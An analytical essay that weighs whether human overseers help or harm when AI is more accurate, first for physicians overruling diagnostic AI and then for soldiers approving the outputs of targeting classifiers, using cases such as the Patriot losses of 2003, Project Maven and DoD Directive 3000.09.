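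Pooling also fails when the people are poor at the task. In another set of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker was therefore little better than a coin toss, and the same calculation puts the vote's accuracy at about 70%, far below the 87% from accepting every AI output.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the advised person, because the tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and some of its advantage comes from that extra labour. Breast screening programmes already pay for two readers, so the second person would not be an extra cost for them.

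### The case against overseers

In August 2026 the journal *JAMA* published an essay entitled "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the technology executive Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their argument in detail. It has four steps:

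1. AI alone already outperforms physicians alone at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is better than a person alone, letting the person correct it makes the result worse.
3. Physicians are unlikely to become better overseers, because experts tend to distrust algorithms and because relying on AI erodes their skills.
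4. AI will keep improving, so the situation in which overseers do harm will become more common.

The authors conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and that keeping a physician in charge of those workflows will probably harm patients.

#### Whether AI already does better

Most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulations. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave Google's experimental system AMIE favourable ratings 97% of the time for drawing out a patient's complaints, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists who worked on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks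 or the internet. A randomised trial with real patients is more convincing, though it addressed a narrow question. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in ordinary practice. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, but doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves. He cited an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary.

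Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in a guest text published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They note that the laypeople in Oxford were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but made worse ones themselves.

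That is a good answer to the objection that AI does better only on prepared cases. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because in the study by Wu and colleagues, more than a quarter of the physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 never sent it a message. The study also rated recommendations rather than patient outcomes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that hospitals have spent decades learning that improving a measurable step in care doesn't always help patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, where a language model improved clinicians' notes without a clear effect on treatment failure.

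#### Whether a physician makes it worse

The essay bases its claim that oversight does harm on Vaccaro and colleagues, the review by Liu and colleagues, and the first GPT-4 trial. These sources support the claim as an average for one arrangement, in which a physician sees the AI's output and can overrule it. They don't support it for every way of combining physicians with AI, since some combinations that pooled diagnoses or divided screening cases did at least as well as the better member.

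Emanuel explained the logic to Southwick using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI leaves physicians so few errors to correct that even rare wrongful overrides could outweigh their corrections. But AI has not yet reached that accuracy on the tasks in the essay. On the complex cases, o3's first diagnosis was wrong 40% of the time. Physicians who corrected only a tenth of those errors would still improve on o3 if they wrongly overrode less than about 7% of its correct diagnoses. For hard diagnoses, the harm from oversight is therefore a forecast, and it depends on how often physicians override the AI as well as how accurate the AI is.

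A reader commenting on a post about the oncologist Vinay Prasad's essay argues that physicians have little to correct in a prepared case because someone has already checked the facts. The reader adds that real medical records contain mistakes that get copied for years, and that finding them is part of a physician's work. If so, studies with clean cases leave out some of the errors a physician would catch. A physician who finds a false entry might improve the AI's answer most by correcting the record it reads, without overruling the AI.

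The essay exempts only radiology. Its authors think collaboration still works best there because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). By their reasoning, the exemption would end once AI alone reliably beats radiologists. The exemption also overstates the benefit of ordinary assistance, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing on average from seeing the predictions. Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar have argued, as RSNA reported, that current evidence favours neither close assistance nor full automation in radiology.

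#### Whether overseers can improve

According to the essay, about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among experts. For loss of skill, the essay cites the inconclusive Polish colonoscopy study. The two tendencies also have opposite effects. Physicians who reject the AI's advice keep practising their own judgement but introduce errors. Physicians whose skills have faded through reliance on the AI are presumably inclined to accept its advice, so they contribute little but also introduce few errors.

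Results so far suggest that the loss may be reducible. When Everett and colleagues redesigned how physicians and GPT-4 exchanged information, physicians scored much closer to the model than they had in the first trial.

The authors point to chess as a possible precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years afterwards a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by 2017 that was no longer true. Medicine may follow the same course, but a chess program has the entire position and the rules determine who has won, while a diagnostic model has only the information someone has entered or recorded.

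### Rare failures

Vaccaro and colleagues give a reason for keeping a person involved even when the AI is more accurate. In fields such as radiology, a few errors may do far more damage than all the others combined, so a person who prevents those errors may be worth having even if overall accuracy is lower.

Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. Nine are minor, and one is potentially fatal and counts as much as 100 minor ones. A physician catches half of all the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, which adds about 20 minor errors. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 97.5%, but total harm also falls, by nearly a third, because the physician catches the potentially fatal error half the time.

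This works only if the physician's mistakes are less harmful than the AI's. If just one of the 20 wrongful overrides were fatal, the physician would increase the total harm. It is also uncertain whether physicians catch the worst errors, because many of those that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. A study that reports only accuracy can't show whether the physician reduces or increases total harm.

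### The medical associations and the authors' interests

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the essay's conclusion. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. A few days after the essay appeared, the AMA released a framework that keeps physicians at the centre of care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte says that performing a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine. Elsewhere he conceded that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but said "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

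Wachter makes a similar point by comparing physicians to hotel doormen. A hotel that installs automatic doors may find out only later that its doorman also greeted guests and watched the street. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Both sides can be right, because a patient may want a physician for comfort and advice without wanting that physician to overrule a better diagnosis. Prasad adds that the person offering comfort need not be a specialist.

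Critics also attacked the authors' financial interests. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, an AI primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also says that a press release called the essay a peer-reviewed study, although it is an opinion piece. Prasad answers that many articles in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like each to appear with a rebuttal by someone who doesn't profit from it.

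The authors' competing interests do not affect the strongest evidence for the claim about oversight, because Vaccaro and colleagues collected it independently and declared no competing interests. Those interests matter more where the authors chose which evidence to count. According to epocrates, the authors dismissed a review of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a reasonable objection when judging how good AI has become, but the GPT-4 trial they cite against oversight is also old, and physicians have had years since then to get used to language models.

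### Responsibility

A further objection would stand even if every step of the essay were correct. In an October 2026 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their view that a human clinician must still answer for treatment decisions, because no AI, however accurate, can take on the duties of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome.

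This leaves open what the responsible person should do when the AI is usually right. A physician could take responsibility for choosing the system, explaining its recommendation and asking what the patient wants, while rarely changing the diagnosis. That would satisfy much of the objection and avoid most of the wrongful overrides. But the physician would also have to answer for decisions they had little part in making, which doctors may not accept. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The same policy would hold hospitals and companies responsible for harm caused by errors in the products they require physicians to use.

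## Whether clinical results apply to identifying military targets

Clinicians who can overrule a more accurate algorithm usually end up less accurate than the algorithm alone. It is tempting to conclude that soldiers who can overrule a targeting classifier will kill more people by mistake than the classifier would. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Where an algorithm beats clinicians, a clinician with the final say usually lowers its accuracy.
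2. Identifying military targets resembles diagnosis in the ways that produce this result.
3. Targeting classifiers identify targets better than people do in the conditions where armed forces use them.
4. Accuracy of identification is the right test for deciding whether a person should supervise a classifier.

If all four premises hold, a rule that a person must approve each strike leads to more deaths. The clinical studies are evidence that the first premise holds on average when one person sees each output and can change it. The other three need military evidence, much less of which is public.

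Whether the clinical results apply to targeting depends largely on whether classifiers identify targets better than people do. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and algorithms tended to outperform either working alone when the person was the better performer. If soldiers still identify targets better than software does, this finding supports human approval.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

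The best-documented case of soldiers supervising a targeting classifier comes from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American air defence system whose software tracks objects in the sky and classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot units killed three aircrew by shooting down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

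The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of failures behind the first loss. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered an automatic "friend or foe" query, had a fault the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met those criteria as it descended towards its base.

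The soldiers had about a minute to decide and fired within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Hawley calls this automation bias. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that training had taught operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

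It is hard, though, to accuse the soldiers who shot down the Tornado of bias in the strict sense. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley reports that operators' training never included this information. The soldiers believed the system was reliable, received no answer to their query and thought a missile was about a minute away, so they had good reason to fire. The people who had decided what the crews would be told made the more serious mistakes. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skills for tracking aircraft.

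Human approval failed to prevent the Patriot deaths, but it did not cause them. The losses are therefore evidence against relying on approval by people who have neither the information nor the training to refuse. They provide little evidence about whether attentive supervisors would introduce errors.

An earlier disaster fits the argument from medicine better. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. This wrongful override killed almost a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot errors. But a few notorious incidents cannot show which kind of mistake is more common, and nobody publishes a count of the times a crew correctly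 held fire.

### Six differences between the clinic and the battlefield

Comparing military targeting with medicine is reasonable, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives both misread mammograms and the Patriot losses as examples of automation bias. But conditions in the two fields differ in ways that affect how many errors a supervisor can correct and how many they are likely to introduce.

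A supervisor is most valuable when he or she has information the algorithm lacks. Radiologists had the clinical history, which CheXpert did not, and a clinical officer in Kenya heard a heart defect through her stethoscope. A soldier may know where friendly units are, what local people normally do at that hour or what a prisoner said that morning. This could make a military supervisor more useful than a radiologist, whose extra information is usually limited to the patient's notes. A supervisor without such information has little to add, as in Kuwait, where the British inquiry thought that a Patriot crew with a better view of the air operation would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

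The supervisor and the classifier often look at the same image. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which soldiers studied satellite images that a program had just scanned, and confirmed its choice of a decommissioned tank as the target. Their agreement was partly a second reading of the same evidence, so it was weaker confirmation than a report from someone on the ground. The Patriot crew had even less evidence than these soldiers, or than the radiologists who read X-rays for themselves. Their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which gave them the software's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. A supervisor who sees only the conclusion is less useful than a clinician who can examine the image.

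Soldiers also have less time than clinicians, although the difference is easy to exaggerate. German radiologists in the PRAIM study spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. But a radiologist with doubts can send the case to a consensus meeting or order another test, while a crew that thinks a missile is coming may not survive the delay. Soldiers may have hours to check a parked vehicle, but armies are trying to use less of that time. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing one target from the algorithm to a missile unit took 743 minutes in a 2020 exercise, and that small teams might soon examine 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, one person approving every target would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing the work would have 72. Time pressure makes supervision less useful than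 in the clinic, and in this case commanders choose much of that pressure.

A supervisor has more chance to correct a classifier when enemy targets are rare, because a larger share of the attacks it recommends are then wrong, even if its specificity is high. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles in the areas Patriot was defending and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. Patriot units shot down two of those flights, so by that count their specificity was above 99.99%. Yet those two made up 18% of their 11 engagements. A supervisor who only approves or vetoes attacks would therefore be judging recommendations that are right 82% of the time, which leaves far more to correct than the specificity suggests. Vetoing 40% of the wrong attacks would reduce the number of errors as long as the supervisor vetoed fewer than about 9% of the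 right ones.

This treats a missed missile and a lost aircraft as equally bad, which they may not be. But where real targets are rare, a veto over attacks is more useful than a clinician's power to change every output, because a clinician can also overturn the many correct all-clears. The nearest medical equivalent is the consensus meeting in Stockholm, where radiologists checked the algorithm's flags. In an area full of enemy vehicles, most flags may be correct, which would make the veto less of an advantage.

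Doctors eventually find out about many of their mistakes, from a biopsy or a cancer that appears a year later. After a strike, there may be nothing left to examine and nobody able to go and look. An army might also count a strike as correct based on the same intelligence that led to it, which would be like checking a radiologist's reading of a mammogram against that same reading. Poor feedback makes supervision less useful, because supervisors cannot learn which outputs to doubt. It also makes it harder to show that the classifier is good enough to work without them.

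Finally, an enemy, unlike a tumour, can study the software that looks for it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes ground combat as deceptive by design, with fighters who camouflage themselves and hide among civilians. According to Army Times, the target that the algorithm found in the 2020 exercise was an inflatable tank. That was the correct target in the exercise, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy. A classifier can therefore become less accurate than it was in tests as soon as the other side learns what it looks for. A person might recognise a disguise meant for software, which makes supervision more useful than in medicine, although armies were already fooling people with decoys long before classifiers existed.

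Medical results cannot show how these effects combine. An operator who has radio contact, time and an awareness of decoys might correct many errors, while one who has three seconds and sees only a symbol on a screen would correct almost none. Studies of radiologists fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Controlled experiments could settle some of this, but the published ones mostly measure whether people change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was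 hidden. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the probability that they changed it after advice from the AI was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them better judges of it.

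However, the figures do not show that anybody relied too much on the AI. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have produced 50%. Someone performing at that level should usually switch when told that an extensively tested system disagrees. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the advice matched their first answer, participants followed a little under half of the advice that contradicted them. For people who were nearly guessing, that could as easily be automation neglect as automation bias.

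Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were much better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the other group. They were also harder to mislead. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates after statistical adjustment were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

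Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This difference is better evidence of good judgement than the cadets' low overall rate of switching, which could also result from stubbornness. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between cadets and the public but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

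How often people reject correct advice is more relevant to the argument from medicine. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that training reduced automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. But they count people as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who had already given the right answer and kept it after the AI gave the same answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the figure greatly exaggerates how often people wrongly overrode the AI.

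Neither experiment can show whether supervision would raise or lower a real classifier's accuracy. The "AI" was a set of messages that were right about half the time, so measuring its accuracy alone would have been uninformative. Participants also had no radio, and no lives depended on their answers.

### Whether classifiers are better than people

The best-known American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts from the army's 18th Airborne Corps.

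On those figures, the premise that classifiers are more accurate than people was false by a wide margin. Software that is wrong in 400 of 1,000 cases leaves a supervisor many errors to correct. A supervisor who corrected 160 of them (40%) would improve overall accuracy as long as they spoiled fewer than 160 of the 600 correct outputs (about 27%).

Accuracy also changed from place to place. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less clearly against green jungle than against yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Mammography software's scores can also shift between clinics, but a clinic can usually reset the threshold before anyone is harmed. An army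 may be unable to do this in time if it gets its first images of a new battlefield after the fighting has started.

These percentages, such as a 60% success rate, also don't measure how often the software labels a family car as a military vehicle, which is the error that matters most to civilians. A classifier could be better than people at finding tanks and still endanger more bystanders if it also mislabels more civilian vehicles. Assessing that risk requires the specificity, or at least the share of flags that are wrong, and the published figures include neither.

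The 2024 comparison is also out of date. Image recognition has improved, and the US military now relies on Maven far more heavily. Lawfare notes reports that Maven's software supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. According to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, AI systems that speed up targeting helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. An American admiral quoted in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* said that people always make the final decision on whether to attack.

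None of these reports includes an error rate. Bateman and Manson (2026) say in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* that how well AI performs on the battlefield remains largely hidden from the public. Manson told NPR (2026) that she had heard claims that the military could control the capacity for error fairly well, and that she thought this needed continual testing. The army is also training software to recognise tanks for a new command system, but ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* gives no result to compare with a soldier's.

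Current classifiers may well identify common equipment in clear images more accurately than people do. However, no public study appears to have compared a current American system with trained analysts on the same targets, or to have added a third group of analysts who see the system's output. Radiology has had studies of that kind for years. The armed forces may have run their own, but until they publish them, outsiders have no good grounds for assuming that the classifier performs better.

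### Reports of brief checks in Gaza

The war in Gaza raised the question of whether human approval can become a formality. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and to search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said officers had only seconds to approve a person Lavender had flagged as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify suspected militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

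Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the account of checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. That would move the blame from hurried officers to the people who set the rules, but it would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

It would also show a limit to what an approver can do. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence, like a screening programme that lowers its threshold, gets more flags and more false alarms. An officer who then faithfully checks each target against the commander's standard will approve most of the false alarms too, however long the check takes. Neither account gives accuracy figures for the officers, the software or the two together, so we cannot tell from them whether human approval reduced errors in Gaza.

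### The law of armed conflict and Directive 3000.09

Even if a classifier identified every object correctly, an attack based on its output could still be unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, the duty of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

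Accurate identification bears mainly on the legal requirements of distinction and target verification. If a classifier correctly identifies an enemy commander's car parked outside a full school, attacking it may still be illegal. A human approver who noticed the school could therefore be useful even if they never corrected a label. Similarly, a doctor's decision to operate depends on the patient's other illnesses and wishes as well as the diagnosis.

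These duties do not explicitly require a person to approve each strike. A commander might try to meet them in advance by limiting where and when a weapon may attack, and what kinds of object it may attack. The duty to take precautions can even support the argument from medicine. If an army knew that its approvers caused more mistaken attacks than they prevented, keeping them would be hard to reconcile with its duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians.

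American policy is similarly flexible about human judgment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect in January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. All weapons must allow operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

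The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every strike. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", but did require senior officials to review most such weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made that review clearer without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and calls for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

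The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on a June presidential order that, according to Just Security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in September 2026, and no new version appears to be public. Congress may also act, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). For now, American policy would let the Pentagon stop requiring approval of individual strikes for some weapons, but not on the basis of a good accuracy score alone.

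### Human judgement and wrongful deaths

Some people want a human to decide because they think humans decide better. Ramos takes this view, at least for close ground combat, and argues that software can calculate probabilities for an ambiguous scene but cannot judge it. For example, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

Ramos's own experience is an awkward example for his argument. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. The snipers and machine gunners may have been looking at the same movement, which would make their reports less independent than they seemed. Ramos accepts that software able to flag contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He wants people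 to make the decision with information from machines. His argument rests largely on what software cannot do, so good enough test results could undermine it.

Shany and Shereshevsky, by contrast, oppose autonomous weapons even if these follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. On a view of this kind, a human being must make any decision to kill, and someone must be able to refuse. No accuracy figure could refute that. But if supervision really leads to more mistaken killings, holding this view means accepting those additional deaths, and the victims' families have little reason to be grateful that a person considered the decision first. The view also doesn't support merely formal approval, because someone who clears a target every 3.6 seconds can hardly consider whether each person should be killed.

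The alternative is to choose whichever arrangement wrongly kills fewer people, which would have favoured the software aboard the *Vincennes*. But a more accurate arrangement can wrongly kill more people if it leads to more strikes. Suppose that an army makes 100 strikes with careful human approval, and 10% hit the wrong target. Without approval, it makes 1,000 strikes, and only 5% hit the wrong target. The number of mistaken strikes has risen from 10 to 50.

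The extra strikes that faster targeting allows might shorten the war and save lives overall, as its supporters could argue, but this is a claim about strategy that comparing soldiers with software cannot test. The number of people who die in each mistaken strike also matters. An approver who let through ten mistaken strikes on empty trucks but stopped one on a crowded bus would score poorly on accuracy despite preventing many deaths.

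Clinical studies can't show how many strikes each arrangement would lead to, how many of those would hit the wrong people or how many people would die as a result. Someone who wants to minimise wrongful deaths needs those numbers and therefore has no reason to accept accuracy as a substitute.

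## What the evidence implies for ways of supervising a targeting classifier

An army that wants a person to supervise a targeting classifier has to choose what that person sees, when they see it and which outputs they can change. Five such arrangements have counterparts in medicine, though some match only loosely.

| Arrangement | Clinical counterpart | Likely failure with weapons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
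| A person sees every output and can change any of them | A radiologist reading X-rays with an algorithm's predictions | Overriding correct outputs, or approving flags out of habit | Strong: more than 100 experiments in many fields, and 52 clinical studies |
| A person judges first, then sees the output | Veterinary radiologists, and physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis | Ignoring the output, or having no time to judge first | Weak: small experiments with mixed results |
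| Only uncertain cases go to a person | Triage in breast screening | Confident errors that nobody sees | Good for using fewer readers, thin for using none |
| A fixed rule combines separate judgements | Votes among physicians and language models | Shared mistakes, and delay | Moderate: large datasets, but mostly simulations |
| A person can stop an attack but not start one | A consensus meeting that dismisses an algorithm's flags | Stopping correct attacks | Indirect: mainly one Stockholm hospital |

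### Approving every output or judging first

In most of the experiments, people could change the algorithm's all-clears as well as its flags. A soldier would rarely review both, because a classifier may clear hundreds of objects for each one it flags, too many to check. Part of the accuracy lost in those experiments presumably came from people overturning correct all-clears. A soldier who reviews only flags cannot make that mistake, but also cannot catch a target the classifier has missed. The clinical average is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy an army would lose.

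Approval may also come before the classifier has identified anything. American policy lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a specific group of targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the policy does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the swarm does, software determines which vehicles belonged to the formation, and no person checks its identifications before the attack. An official could still truthfully say that a human had approved the strike.

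Judging first avoids that problem, but it requires time and access to the sensor data. An analyst studying a parked vehicle may have both, but the Patriot crew in 2003 had only a minute and a symbol on a screen. Even with enough time, people who have committed to a judgment may make little use of the algorithm's output, as happened with the veterinary radiologists, although the physicians who used GPT-4 after judging first seem to have gained from it.

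Recording a first judgement may be more useful as a check on the approvers. If an army hid the classifier's label on a random sample of flags until the approver had answered, it would learn how well its approvers identify targets unaided and whether that ability was declining. This would take far less time than having approvers judge first in every case.

### Uncertain cases and fixed rules

Clinical support for delegating decisions to software is narrow. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. Companies and researchers have since introduced workflows without a reader, but these let software decide alone only on clearly normal examinations. The military equivalent is a classifier that discards objects it classifies as harmless with high confidence and passes every object it flags to a person.

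Letting a classifier attack without review when it is confident would save more time, but screening research provides almost no evidence to support this. Christian Leibig's simulation let software act alone on highly suspicious mammograms, but the software would only have recalled patients for more tests, and doctors can correct an unnecessary recall.

Suppose a classifier produces 50 wrong flags and is highly confident about 20 of them. A supervisor who stops 40% of the wrong flags they review would stop 20 if they reviewed all 50, but only 12 if the confident ones led to attacks without review. An enemy also has good reason to cause confident errors, for example by parking an inflatable tank in the open.

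Passing cases between software and a person creates risks of its own. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team's hazard analysis of a drone flown by a neural network, done after the mandatory safety reviews but before the first test flight. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the person and the software. Testers made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

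If a fixed rule combines the judgments, the right rule depends on which kind of error is worse. A majority vote treats false alarms and misses alike. In breast screening, one radiologist's suspicion is usually enough to send a mammogram to a consensus meeting, which makes sense when overlooking a cancer is worse than taking another look. An army worried about killing the wrong people would need the opposite rule, attacking only if the person and the classifier have separately identified the object as a target.

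Even this rule would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003. The Patriot crew had little evidence of their own to check the software's label against, so their agreement would have counted as a second opinion even though it was not independent.

### A veto over attacks

A veto can work in two ways. The weapon may have to wait for consent, which makes it semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, or it may attack unless somebody intervenes, which makes it operator-supervised. Just Security reports that the American weapons company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as suitable for operator-supervised use, but that in the field an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. The choice matters most when time runs out, because if the supervisor is distracted, the attack goes ahead only if the weapon doesn't need consent.

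When the supervisor decides in time, the arithmetic is the same for both. Suppose a classifier scans 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. Its sensitivity is 95%, so on average it flags 47.5 of the targets and misses 2.5. A supervisor reviews the flags and stops 40% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the correct ones. The table gives the average number of errors without and with the veto at three levels of specificity.

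| Specificity | Wrong attacks | Missed targets | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 → 28.5 | 2.5 → 4.9 | 50 → 33.4 |
| 99.5% | 4.75 → 2.85 | 2.5 → 4.9 | 7.25 → 7.7 |
| 99.95% | 0.48 → 0.29 | 2.5 → 4.9 | 3.0 → 5.2 |

At 95% specificity, the supervisor reduces total errors by a third. At 99.5%, the supervisor slightly lowers overall accuracy but still prevents two out of every five wrong attacks. A study that reported only accuracy would support removing the supervisor in that case, even though the army would then attack more innocent people.

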